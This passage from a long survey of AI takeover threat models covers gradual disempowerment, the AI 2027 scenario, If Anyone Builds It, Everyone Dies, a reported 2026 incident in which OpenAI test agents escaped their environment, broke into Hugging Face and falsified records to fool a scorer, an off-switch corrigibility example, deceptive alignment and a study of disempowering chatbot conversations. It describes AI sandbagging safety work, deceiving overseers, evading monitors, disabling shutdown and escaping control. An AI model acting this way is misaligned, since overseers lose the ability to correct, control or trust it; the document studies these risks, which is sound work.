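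An important limit of the comparison with the aristocracy is that the aristocrats lost their position to other people, who could own factories, sue in court and stand for parliament. If AI systems can't own anything, the shift from land to factories and the rise of new companies that most investors can't buy into only move wealth from some people to others. Wealth that leaks from human owners also needs a recipient, and Millidge has in mind AI agents that trade on their own account. He sees little direct economic incentive to build such agents, and recommends preventing the growth of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and pay for their own operation.

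His last reason applies even if AI never owns property, because shareholders have trouble directing a company they can't understand. The insurance company at the beginning of this history, for example, had human owners throughout.

Inherited fortunes might also last longer than Millidge expects. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, AI could make the world more stable and give people more control over the wealth they leave to their descendants, which would remove some of the upheavals that used to break up large estates. In that case, a global progressive tax on capital would be almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The two forecasts conflict about who would hold the wealth, but in both, people who have only wages could expect little influence.

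Not everyone thinks a peaceful loss of human influence would be bad. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* agreed that it was probably inevitable, and thought people object to it mainly out of loyalty to their own species. Kulveit and colleagues would call it an enormous loss even if nobody became poorer, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen ends. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

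### Would people resist?

In August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences raised a sociological objection, arguing that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The feedback in their scenarios always makes matters worse, but real societies also have feedback that slows a process down, as when workers who lose their jobs organise against whatever replaced them.

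Jedlička can point to many examples of workers resisting new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules about AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička imagines two hostile camps, one of people whose living depends on the AI industry and the other of people it has displaced.

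People may also act long before AI has the effects they fear. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He calls a break in society a "social singularity" if it is caused by the expectation of very advanced AI and is powerful enough to change how, or whether, anyone builds it. A forecast of disempowerment could then help prevent disempowerment.

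Jedlička's charge that the two papers ignore opposition is mostly right but somewhat too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes partial recoveries, and she describes citizens resisting surveillance, although in her account their resistance only leads the government to watch them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolution as a last resort and expect an automated security force to make it much harder. Jedlička acknowledges this discussion but considers it only a passing one.

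His historical examples also leave room for doubt. Mechanisation continued despite machine-breaking, whose direct effects he accepts were often short-lived. The striking writers had more success, but the studios still needed scripts. A general strike would halt an economy in which people did 60 per cent of the work, but would only be a nuisance if they did 5 per cent. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, before machines have replaced the strikers and the police, but that is also when the damage is hardest to see and many people's incomes may still be rising.

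Countries would probably respond differently, too. Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tighter control over companies. "Gradual Disempowerment" answers that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence. How much these national differences would protect people depends on how large the benefits are and whether the cautious countries can defend themselves.

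Jedlička doesn't predict that resistance would succeed. A failed uprising might strengthen the people already in charge, and he accepts that some paths could still end in the disempowerment the two papers describe. He also thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a revolution broke out with almost no warning.

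## Sudden takeover restated: AI 2027 and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

*Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in January 2025, and by the end of September two widely read works had restated the sudden-takeover account. In the scenario *AI 2027*, people hand over so much to AI that the final takeover meets hardly any resistance. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, however careful its makers were.

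### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from 2025 to the end of human life in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo had argued in 2019 that a soft takeoff could still let one actor dominate, and Scott Alexander had imagined the fully automated economy. A third author, Eli Lifland, explained their purpose in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He thought many people said there would be some sort of AI takeover, but few had worked through what it would look like.

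OpenBrain plans to automate AI research before anything else. In early 2026 its AI makes research on better algorithms 1.5 times as fast, and a year later about three times as fast. By September 2027 the company is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they speed up research only about fiftyfold, to a year's progress every week, because they have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of computers.

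In AI 2027, OpenBrain's staff stop understanding the work well before they lose authority over it. In April 2027 they need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, so they use the older Agent-2 to help them. By June most of them have nothing useful to add. A researcher who suggests an experiment may get back a report that the AIs tried it three weeks ago and it didn't work. By September Agent-3 is checking Agent-4, which is smarter and thinks in an internal code that Agent-3 can't read. Each step saves time in the race with DeepCent, a Chinese company about two months behind, and nobody at OpenBrain ever decides to stop understanding its AI.

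Up to this point the story could be about the insurance company, but Agent-4 has aims of its own. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but rewarded honesty only when somebody could check it. Agent-4 therefore wants to succeed and to push research forward, and it treats its rules much as an ambitious chief executive treats regulations.

Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, although it handles OpenBrain's computer security. An escape would probably be noticed eventually, and by staying it can design its successor, which it plans to make loyal to itself instead of to OpenBrain. AI 2027 acknowledges that this prediction could be wrong. An AI might escape if it found that controlling its successor was too hard, or if it expected a rushed and ineffective punishment. But if the prediction is right, boxing an AI achieves little once its owners have given it their most important work to do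 inside the box.

Agent-4 gets caught anyway. Agent-3 notices that adding random noise to Agent-4's workings improves its performance on some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing that work badly. A committee of company and government representatives considers the evidence, which is suggestive but not conclusive, and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

| Date in the scenario | What happens | Handover or seizure |
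|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Every OpenBrain researcher becomes the manager of a team of AIs | Handover |
| June 2027 | Most human researchers can no longer contribute | Handover |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 sabotages safety research and plans a successor loyal to itself | Preparation for seizure |
| October 2027 | The committee votes to keep using Agent-4 | Handover |
| November 2027 | The successor, Agent-5, misleads the committee, which gives it more autonomy | Handover obtained by deceit |
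| 2028 | Agent-5 persuades American commanders to take people out of military decisions, and Chinese AI does the same in Beijing | Handover obtained by deceit |
| 2029 | The two countries' AIs negotiate a peace and a shared successor, which secretly serves them both | Seizure, disguised as a treaty |
| Mid-2030 | The successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons | Open seizure |

Most of the rows describe people giving something away. The killing takes hours, but AI 2027 gives December 2027, two and a half years earlier, as the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. In the meantime, the economy booms and displaced workers receive a luxurious income. Agent-5 might already be able to stage a coup, but it prefers to wait because people could still shut it down. Someone living in 2029 would see roughly what Kulveit and his co-authors call relative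 disempowerment, with people growing richer as they lose influence.

This is a sudden takeover because Agent-5's advice serves a hidden goal. If Agent-5 were trying to do what its operators wanted, it would presumably have warned the generals instead of frightening them. People might still have become dependent on it, but nothing in the story would explain the massacre.

The scenario also has a second ending, in which two members of the same committee change their minds and it votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches Agent-4's copies contradicting one another, shuts them down, and builds a weaker system whose reasoning people can read. A small group of executives and officials then holds power, which is dangerous in a different way. The outcome here depends on the individuals on one committee, whereas Critch's production web reaches the same end whoever runs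 the companies. But any committee would face pressure from DeepCent, and readers who think that pressure is strong enough will find the second ending less believable than the first.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors described much of the scenario as guesswork. The year 2027 was their most likely date, and their median estimates were later. In early 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had gone at very roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, Agent-4 arrives 29 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, it would arrive after about 45 months, at the end of 2028. But the grading covers the least controversial part of the story. Good forecasts about coding assistants are only slight evidence that a system like Agent-4 would have secret aims, or that a committee would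 vote to keep it.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later AI Futures Project scenario made with the team's help, begins with a four-way race instead of a single leading AI. In that race, three American companies compete for customers and investment. The sudden account no longer depends, as it did in 2008, on one project being far ahead of everyone else.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

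Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had imagined a takeover in a week, returned to the subject in September 2025 with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also its conclusion. They apply it to any superintelligence built with something like present techniques and present understanding, whoever builds it. The argument goes roughly like this:

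1. Engineers don't design a modern AI part by part. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read off from the numbers what it wants.
2. A system trained to achieve one thing can end up wanting another. Natural selection "trained" people to reproduce, and they invented contraception and sweeteners without calories.
3. Few of the strange goals an AI might end up with would be best served by a world full of free and healthy people.
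4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, even if nobody can predict how. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without knowing which moves it will play.
5. Engineers can practise only on AIs too weak to kill them. Their methods then have to work the first time on one that is strong enough.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which is a more general form of Yudkowsky's old worry about microscopic smiling faces. This form no longer requires programmers to choose a foolish target, since they could choose a perfect one and still get a system that cares about something else.

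Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the argument with a story about an AI called Sable. Its owner, Galvanic, runs it overnight on an enormous number of processors to work on famous math problems. Sable reasons in a form Galvanic can't read, and during the run it works out how to pursue its own aims without being corrected. Businesses then start using it. Copies escape to computers Galvanic doesn't control, make money and manipulate people into helping. Eventually Sable releases a virus that gives huge numbers of people cancer.

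The survivors need AI to design their treatments and robots to replace the workers who have died, so they give Sable's copies more computers and factories. Sable makes itself far more intelligent only after this, and then kills the remaining humans.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* nearly reverses the order of events in *AI 2027*. Sable escapes and starts to act against people before most of the handover takes place, and it creates the emergency that makes them hand over control. But Sable needs the handover too. Even the best-known advocates of the sudden account now describe an AI that depends for a long time on people to run its power stations, whereas the AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 version got past that stage in a week.

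The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the comparison with evolution because developers choose an AI's training data, test the result and try again, whereas natural selection did none of this deliberately. He also thought Yudkowsky and Soares moved too quickly from an AI with imperfect goals to one with catastrophic goals. An AI that cares about people somewhat less than its makers hoped is misaligned, but it would not necessarily kill people.

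Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, focused on the fifth step. She argued that engineers get only one attempt if AI improves in a sudden leap, but that the book gives little argument for such a leap. If each system is only a little stronger than the last, a method that worked on one will probably need only small changes to work on the next.

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that some AI must still be the first that could win, however small the steps leading up to it. A system that had been waiting for its chance would change its behaviour at that point, even if its abilities had barely changed. This is the treacherous turn again, and it supports the fifth step only for systems that already have a hidden goal and enough patience. It doesn't explain why nobody would have discovered the goal in the years before. Given Collier's criticism, the book's argument therefore shows that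 catastrophe is possible, but doesn't establish the near certainty expressed in its title.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The agents were taking a hacking test, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what they could do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

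OpenAI had meant to keep each agent separate, but the agents improvised a message board. Two employees of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in.

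The agents had already found a way to work out the answers to their tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got each answer and reject any they had obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' break-in at another company seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check.

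This is good evidence for part of the second step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. OpenAI wanted a model that solved problems, and got one that would attack a third party for a better score. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model, it found that complex cheating had become more common during the run and that training had then reinforced it. MacAskill is right that developers can inspect and correct an AI in ways evolution never could, but in this case OpenAI had that opportunity and noticed the problem too late.

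The incident is much weaker evidence for a hidden plan to take power. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group, which looks a little like Christiano's influence-seeking. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the rest. But the large projects on the board were still about passing a test. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contained small falsifications. Every reason the investigators saw an agent give was about fooling the automated scorer, not people, but this is only partly comforting because people rely on the same records.

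A treacherous turn would also require patience, which the agents did not show. They attacked a company for very little gain and wrote down what they were doing. One agent paused when it saw that it had no permission to harm a real company's systems, but another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. In this respect, the incident fits the view that weaker systems will make clumsy attempts that warn people.

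People then have to act on it. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using an earlier message board. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert connected it to the hacking test and advised that the run did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. In early July the company repaired the damage the agents had done, and it restarted its tests on the 7th. By the next day the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. People in Bostrom's story about the truck and the drone also deal with each failure as it comes and carry on.

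#### How far it went

Hugging Face lost control of some of its systems for a few days, and the agents had no access after 13 July. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI noticed on 19 July and started shutting down the tests. On 20 July it linked the activity to the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had made public four days earlier. OpenAI later locked away the research model and delayed some of its most advanced training.

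The agents escaped, but eleven days after they set up the new board, people were switching them off. This was not a loss of control by Bengio and colleagues' definition, because people regained control without extreme cost. Sable survives its escape because it has money, helpers and copies on other people's machines. The published reports describe no comparable foothold that outlasted OpenAI's response. The steps between escaping and ruling the world are still as speculative as they were in 2008, including the claim that a sufficiently clever machine would find a way to complete them.

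The incident is more informative about coordination. Richard Ngo had found it hard to imagine moderately powerful AI systems acting together against people. These agents divided up the work and appointed coordinators, and hundreds of them changed plans within hours, although nobody had set them up to cooperate. They also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. But nearly all of them were copies of one model, and the rest came from the same company. Copies of one model have similar training and may see a situation in much the same way. The treaty in *AI 2027* requires a bargain between American and Chinese systems with different goals, and cooperation among near-identical agents is weak evidence about whether such systems could trust each other.

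Like OpenBrain, the investigators also relied on AI to examine AI. Wijk and his colleagues had six days to study more than a thousand very long records, too many to read themselves, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 worth of computing. Their main tool was GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself played a smaller part in the incident. They had no access to the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI limited them to seven questions, none of which covered whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their count of the agents is probably sound. Their finding on motive comes from a careful reading of what agents wrote while working, and it doesn't establish what a differently trained system would do.

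A more patient group of agents could have used the same position to stay hidden inside the company and influence the next model, as Agent-4 does. How much they would gain from this depends on the share of the company's research that AI is already doing.

### How much AI research people have handed over

The figures on this come from the companies themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude was writing about 80 per cent of Anthropic's code by mid-2026, but writing code is only one part of research.

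AI systems have also become better at reproducing published research. In 2024, on one test, they could reproduce a paper's results from its code and data about 20 per cent of the time. Fifteen months later they had more or less mastered the test, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Reproducing results is closer to research than writing code is, but it is much easier than choosing what to investigate.

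These numbers support the opening of *AI 2027* better than they support the rest of it. A company is handing over much of the work behind its research for ordinary commercial reasons. The numbers also fit the gradual account, in which people delegate because they benefit from it. We can't tell from them whether Claude has any hidden aim or whether a faster research process would lead to an intelligence explosion.

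The pressure on human checking is easier to see. Claude now writes so much of Anthropic's code that human review has become the slowest step, according to The Next Web. Suppose a piece of software used to take ten days, seven to write and three to review. If AI cuts the writing to half a day, the job takes three and a half days. Skipping the review would then save about 86 per cent of the time, up from 30 per cent before. The review is just as useful as it was, but much more tempting to skip. OpenBrain's staff give in to a similar temptation when they let one AI check another.

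None of this makes the delegation irreversible. Whether Anthropic could take the work back depends on how long its staff would take to do it without Claude, and how far the company would fall behind in the meantime. If Claude writes 80 per cent of the code, doing without it could mean an awkward month, or staff could have permanently lost the skills they need. A better test than that percentage would be Langdon Winner's old proposal to disconnect the system in one department for a while and see what people can no longer do.

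Anthropic worries more about competitors than about lost skills. It has called for a system that would let laboratories in several countries slow down together and verify that the others were doing so. It argues that if one laboratory stopped alone, the only result would be that another took the lead. Butler's manufacturer was in the same position, though the argument is also convenient for a company that would rather not stop alone. OpenAI did delay its most advanced training after July without waiting for such a system. Its agents had just taken over one of its own research clusters, which is a stronger reason to delay than most companies will have.

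## How the two accounts shaped research

What researchers believe about AI risk should affect what they work on. Someone who fears a treacherous turn will want tests for deception, while someone who fears the production web may prefer to study competition between companies. But researchers also need a problem they know how to study, a system to study it on, and funding. These needs sometimes favour one account over the other, regardless of which is more likely to be true.

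### What researchers believed in 2020

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 of them replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the cause:

- **Superintelligence.** A single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
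- **Part II of *What failure looks like*.** Many AI systems seek influence and then fail catastrophically.
- **Part I of the same post.** AI systems pursue easily measured goals, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
- **War.** People fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI.
- **Misuse.** Somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe.

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent. Individual answers varied much more than these similar medians suggest. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, and nearly everyone gave at least one scenario 10 per cent or less.

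Medians can hide this sort of disagreement. Suppose three people each give 60 per cent to a different scenario and 5 per cent to each of the other two. The median for every scenario is 5 per cent, although each person gives the three together 70 per cent. Something similar happened in the survey, where the median respondent gave a total of 50 per cent to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control. The respondents weren't very sure of their answers either, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6.

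Belief in the classic sudden takeover had apparently weakened, as 69 per cent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warn that these people may simply have come to expect some other catastrophe first. A researcher who knew of two equally likely scenarios would give each 50 per cent. If she later learned of three more that were just as likely, she would lower each to 20 per cent without changing her mind about how a superintelligence would behave.

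The survey is a weaker guide to belief in a gradual handover. Part I comes closest, but its machines pursue the wrong goals, and Critch did not publish the production web until the following year. Respondents also interpreted the question in different ways. The definition covered any catastrophe that people could have avoided by making different decisions about AI, which might include a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases.

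Researchers divided their attention among the scenarios much less evenly than they divided their probability estimates. According to Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than any of the others, most of which had been described only in blog posts. This was partly because almost all the alternatives had become prominent within the previous four years.

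### Which stories suggested projects

In 2022 a team at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind reviewed the field's threat models, or accounts of how AI could lead to a catastrophe (Kenton, Shah, Lindner and colleagues, *Threat Model Literature Review*). The team judged each threat model by how much it would help them come up with alignment projects and choose between them. They added that they were not judging each work as a whole.

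In his report on power-seeking AI, Joe Carlsmith broke the argument that AI will take over into six claims, estimated the probability of each, and arrived at about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070. The report's reviewers liked this breakdown because it helps people find where they disagree. But Carlsmith didn't explain how developers would arrive at a power-seeking system, and the reviewers thought this made it hard to come up with concrete research questions.

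Ajeya Cotra told a much more specific story, in which a company trains a single model, called Alex, by having people rate its work on many different tasks. Alex learns that it is a machine in training and which answers its raters will score highly, even when the raters are mistaken. It behaves well while people are in charge. Later, many copies of Alex do scientific research, people's control weakens, and Alex can gain more by seizing power than by pleasing them. The story applies Bostrom's idea of the treacherous turn to the training methods that AI companies were using. Researchers can test several parts of it, such as whether a model can tell that it is in training and whether it then behaves differently.

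The review lists only the production web and Part I of Christiano's post under the interaction of multiple systems. The reviewers found the production web plausible because society already has similar problems, citing fossil fuel companies as an example. They noted as a weakness that commenters thought it would no longer threaten human survival once people could align individual systems. They credited Part I with resembling things that already happen in science and on social media, but suspected that people might solve the problem with AI's help, even without a special effort.

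Christiano's comments suggest that he imagined the AI systems in Part I seeking power. The reviewers knew this but analysed a slightly different version without power-seeking, partly because many people understood the story that way and partly because this version differed most from the other threat models.

A team that builds and studies machine-learning systems has good reason to prefer stories that suggest experiments on those systems. But a story about competition between companies would rank low by this standard, even if it were the most likely to come true.

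### From the off switch to capability thresholds

The first research on sudden takeover did not need an AI to experiment on. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes how speculation gave way in the 2000s to more rigorous reasoning that used decision theory and Bayesian probability. AI research in general was then moving towards models of rational behaviour, and writers on safety could work out on paper what an ideally rational machine would do.

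They applied this to oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions, and to corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. An invented example shows why corrigibility is difficult. A system will get 100 points if it finishes its task, and it estimates a 20 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off first. It loses 1 point if it disables the switch. Its designers try to make it accept the switch by awarding it points for being switched off.

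| Award for being switched off | Value of leaving the switch alone | Value of disabling it | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 99 | Disables the switch |
| 90 | 98 | 99 | Disables the switch |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | Leaves the switch alone |
| 120 | 104 | 99 | Leaves it alone, and has a reason to get itself switched off |

If the system gets no award for being shut down, it disables the switch, even though it isn't hostile to its operators. If the award is too large, it might misbehave so that they will shut it down. The designers have to match the award closely to what the system expects to gain by continuing to run, and that expectation changes as it learns. The problem follows from Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's assumption that a capable system will protect its ability to pursue its goal. It hardly arises for the insurance company described at the beginning, whose software never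 resists anyone.

When language models became capable enough to study, researchers could look for the treacherous turn in practice, as in the experiments described earlier on models that recognise tests. Evan Hubinger's account of deceptive alignment, which the *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises, also suggests looking inside the model. Hubinger compares a model's designers to a God who wants people to follow the Bible, and three kinds of model to people who follow it for different reasons. Jesus Christ already wants what God wants. Martin Luther cares about obeying the Bible and studies it closely. Blaise Pascal doesn't care about the Bible but behaves well to avoid going to hell. Hubinger thinks training is most likely to produce a model like Pascal, because giving a model longer-term goals of its own is an easier change than teaching it exactly what its designers want.

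All three would pass the same behavioural test. If developers inspect the model's internal workings and penalise any deception until no more appears, Hubinger expects them to end up with a model whose deception their tools can't detect. To address a fear that began with a story about a sandbox, he instead suggests using the tools early in training, before the model has learned to deceive.

AI companies have turned related fears into capability thresholds. A company decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, tests its models for them, and commits to stronger safeguards for any model that has them. It might require tighter security for a model that can copy itself onto other computers without help. The hacking test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face measured an ability of this kind.

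Kulveit and colleagues connect such tests and frameworks to two fears, a takeover by misaligned AI and deliberate misuse. Fear of misuse probably explains much of why they exist. A threshold for an AI's ability to help someone build a biological weapon makes sense even if no AI ever has a goal of its own, so the fact that companies set thresholds does not show that they accepted the sudden account.

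Thresholds suit both fears because both concern what a particular model can do. Thresholds are much less useful against a gradual handover. Suppose one insurer uses a model to advise its clerks in January, and by December 200 insurers let the same model settle claims alone. Every test of the model would give the same result in both months, even though people had given up far more control by December.

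In Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work), Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025) name four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They concentrate on technical approaches to the first two. To counter misuse, they propose finding dangerous capabilities early and then protecting them with security, restricted access and monitoring.

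Allan Dafoe, who had co-written the 2019 essay on structural risk, and Zachary Kenton, who had worked on the 2022 review, both helped write the plan. They knew the gradual stories well, so ignorance can't explain why the plan is mostly about something else. A technical plan for one company may be the wrong place to deal with competition between companies.

### Critch's ranking of research areas

Andrew Critch thought the field's priorities were badly wrong. In May 2020 he and David Krueger published a long report on existential safety, which relates 29 research directions to existential risk. CHAI's *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020), an announcement from the Berkeley centre where Critch worked, highlights the report's concept of "prepotence", a property weaker than superintelligence that would probably appear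 sooner and would still be enough to threaten humanity's existence.

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, published that November, Critch (2020) assessed areas of AI research that already had groups working on them by how much contributing to them, or learning from them, might reduce existential risk. He considered contributions to AI alignment "generally unhelpful to existential safety" and gave a far higher rating to computational social choice, which studies how algorithms can combine many people's preferences, for instance in voting.

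Critch used similar reasoning in the production web, which he published a few months later. He argued that if everyone had an AI that served them faithfully, events would happen faster and society would become harder to understand. People would need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. He did not expect making each system more loyal to its user to help, and thought it might hasten a destructive outcome. He wanted researchers to design AI that fits into society, whose workings are transparent and whose benefits and fairness other people can check.

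Paul Christiano disagreed with Critch in the comments, partly about robustness, meaning how reliably a system copes with situations unlike its training. Critch argued that companies release a product once it is reliable enough. If the required level is 99 per cent, better robustness research might bring the release forward from 2030 to 2028, but customers would get a product that is 99 per cent reliable either way. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. In that case, research that makes reliability easier to achieve would also lead them to sell more reliable products. Which of them is right probably depends on the industry, since an airline can't sacrifice much safety for speed but a chatbot maker can.

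Christiano also returned to his argument that alignment is directly useful, because if developers can control what AI systems try to do, fewer systems will competently do things that nobody wants. He agreed that aligned AI would leave many important problems unsolved. But he thought the best responses were to improve institutions and to make AI better at tasks that help society make good decisions, and he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do either.

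Sammy Martin, another commenter, gave a better reason for technical research on these problems. Experiments with simple AI agents whose individual and common interests conflict might reveal that AI systems coordinate in some harmful way that people don't. This would be hard to learn by studying human institutions alone, and regulators could prepare for it once they knew.

Daniel Filan worried about a different part of Critch's proposal, that technical researchers should help meet the public's demands for accountable AI. He pointed out that such demands are often unjust or ineffective. For example, established companies may influence a regulator until its rules mainly keep out new competitors. Critch, who had praised the European Union's data protection law despite its faults, replied that the law had started a process in which governments have a say over what companies' systems may do with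 information about people. Even so, Filan's point limits what a computer scientist can contribute, because a technique for enforcing rules can enforce bad rules as well as good ones.

Martin's suggestion belongs to the field now usually called cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can reach and keep agreements with each other and with people. The boards in the production web lack a way to reach and keep such agreements.

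Research on cooperation could also make a sudden takeover easier. The revolt Christiano describes succeeds only if enough AI systems join it, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident did a lot of damage by cooperating with one another. A method that helps AI systems keep promises to each other might prevent a price war or an armed conflict, but it might also help them act against their overseers. Someone who believes only one of the two accounts could easily miss this tradeoff.

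### Measuring the loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) proposed several ways to measure whether people were losing influence. Four are listed below, each with an obvious difficulty.

| Proposed measure | What it might reveal | How it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital | How much of the economy has stopped depending on people | Many products combine AI with human work |
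| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Who directs investment and production | A manager who approves every recommendation may still count as the decision-maker |
| Share of popular writing, music and film made mainly by AI | Whether people still produce their own culture | People may choose or edit what the AI makes |
| Complexity of legislation | Whether citizens can understand the law without AI | Human lawmakers also write incomprehensible laws |

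Because of the second difficulty, a count of AI-made decisions would have missed most of what happened at the insurance company. The count would have been zero while clerks approved every claim, even though they almost always agreed with the software. A better measure might be how often people overrule AI and whether they are right when they do.

Kulveit and his co-authors admit that nobody has an outside standard for how well a society serves its people. An AI developer can compare a model's answer with a correct one, but there is no correct version of a country's culture to compare it with. They also ask how to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence, and where the points of no return might be.

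"Gradual Disempowerment" offers remedies that are less developed than its ways of measuring the problem. It suggests limits on AI ownership of property, taxes on revenue from AI, and required human oversight of critical decisions. It predicts that these would mainly be stopgaps, because the more profit a rule prevents, the more a company gains by avoiding it. It proposes faster democratic processes and AI delegates that would represent people's interests for the longer term. It also calls for research on "ecosystem alignment", which would study how to keep a whole society of people and machines serving human values, though this is closer to a request for a new field than a project ready to start.

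### A study of real conversations

Two of the paper's authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, soon worked with Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic on a study of AI use. *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on the company's consumer website from one week in December 2025.

The researchers defined a person as situationally disempowered if the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Conversations rarely show what a user's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. In a severe case, a chatbot might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user might hand over decisions in many parts of their life.

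One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers studied summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of users' messages.

About 0.076 per cent of conversations, or roughly one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent would still be 76,000.

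The researchers also found signs that some of the harm had already occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018 per cent, users had acted on AI advice in ways that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, with typical remarks such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because users who regret something may never return to tell the chatbot.

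In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Training a model to please its users could therefore make the problem worse, much as Christiano feared in Part I. The researchers tested this with 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering replies. Picking the replies scored highest by one of the models that score responses during training did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

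The rate of potential disempowerment in the rated conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. Newer models may have behaved differently, users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different kinds of people may have started leaving ratings.

The exact percentages warrant caution. The data come from one company's chatbot, and each conversation was analysed separately, so nobody could follow a user from week to week. More than 95 per cent of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a fairly easy standard on a four-level scale. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Mistakes also matter more when counting something rare. If the AI wrongly rated just one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of the 0.076 per cent.

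#### Why individual harm is a different problem

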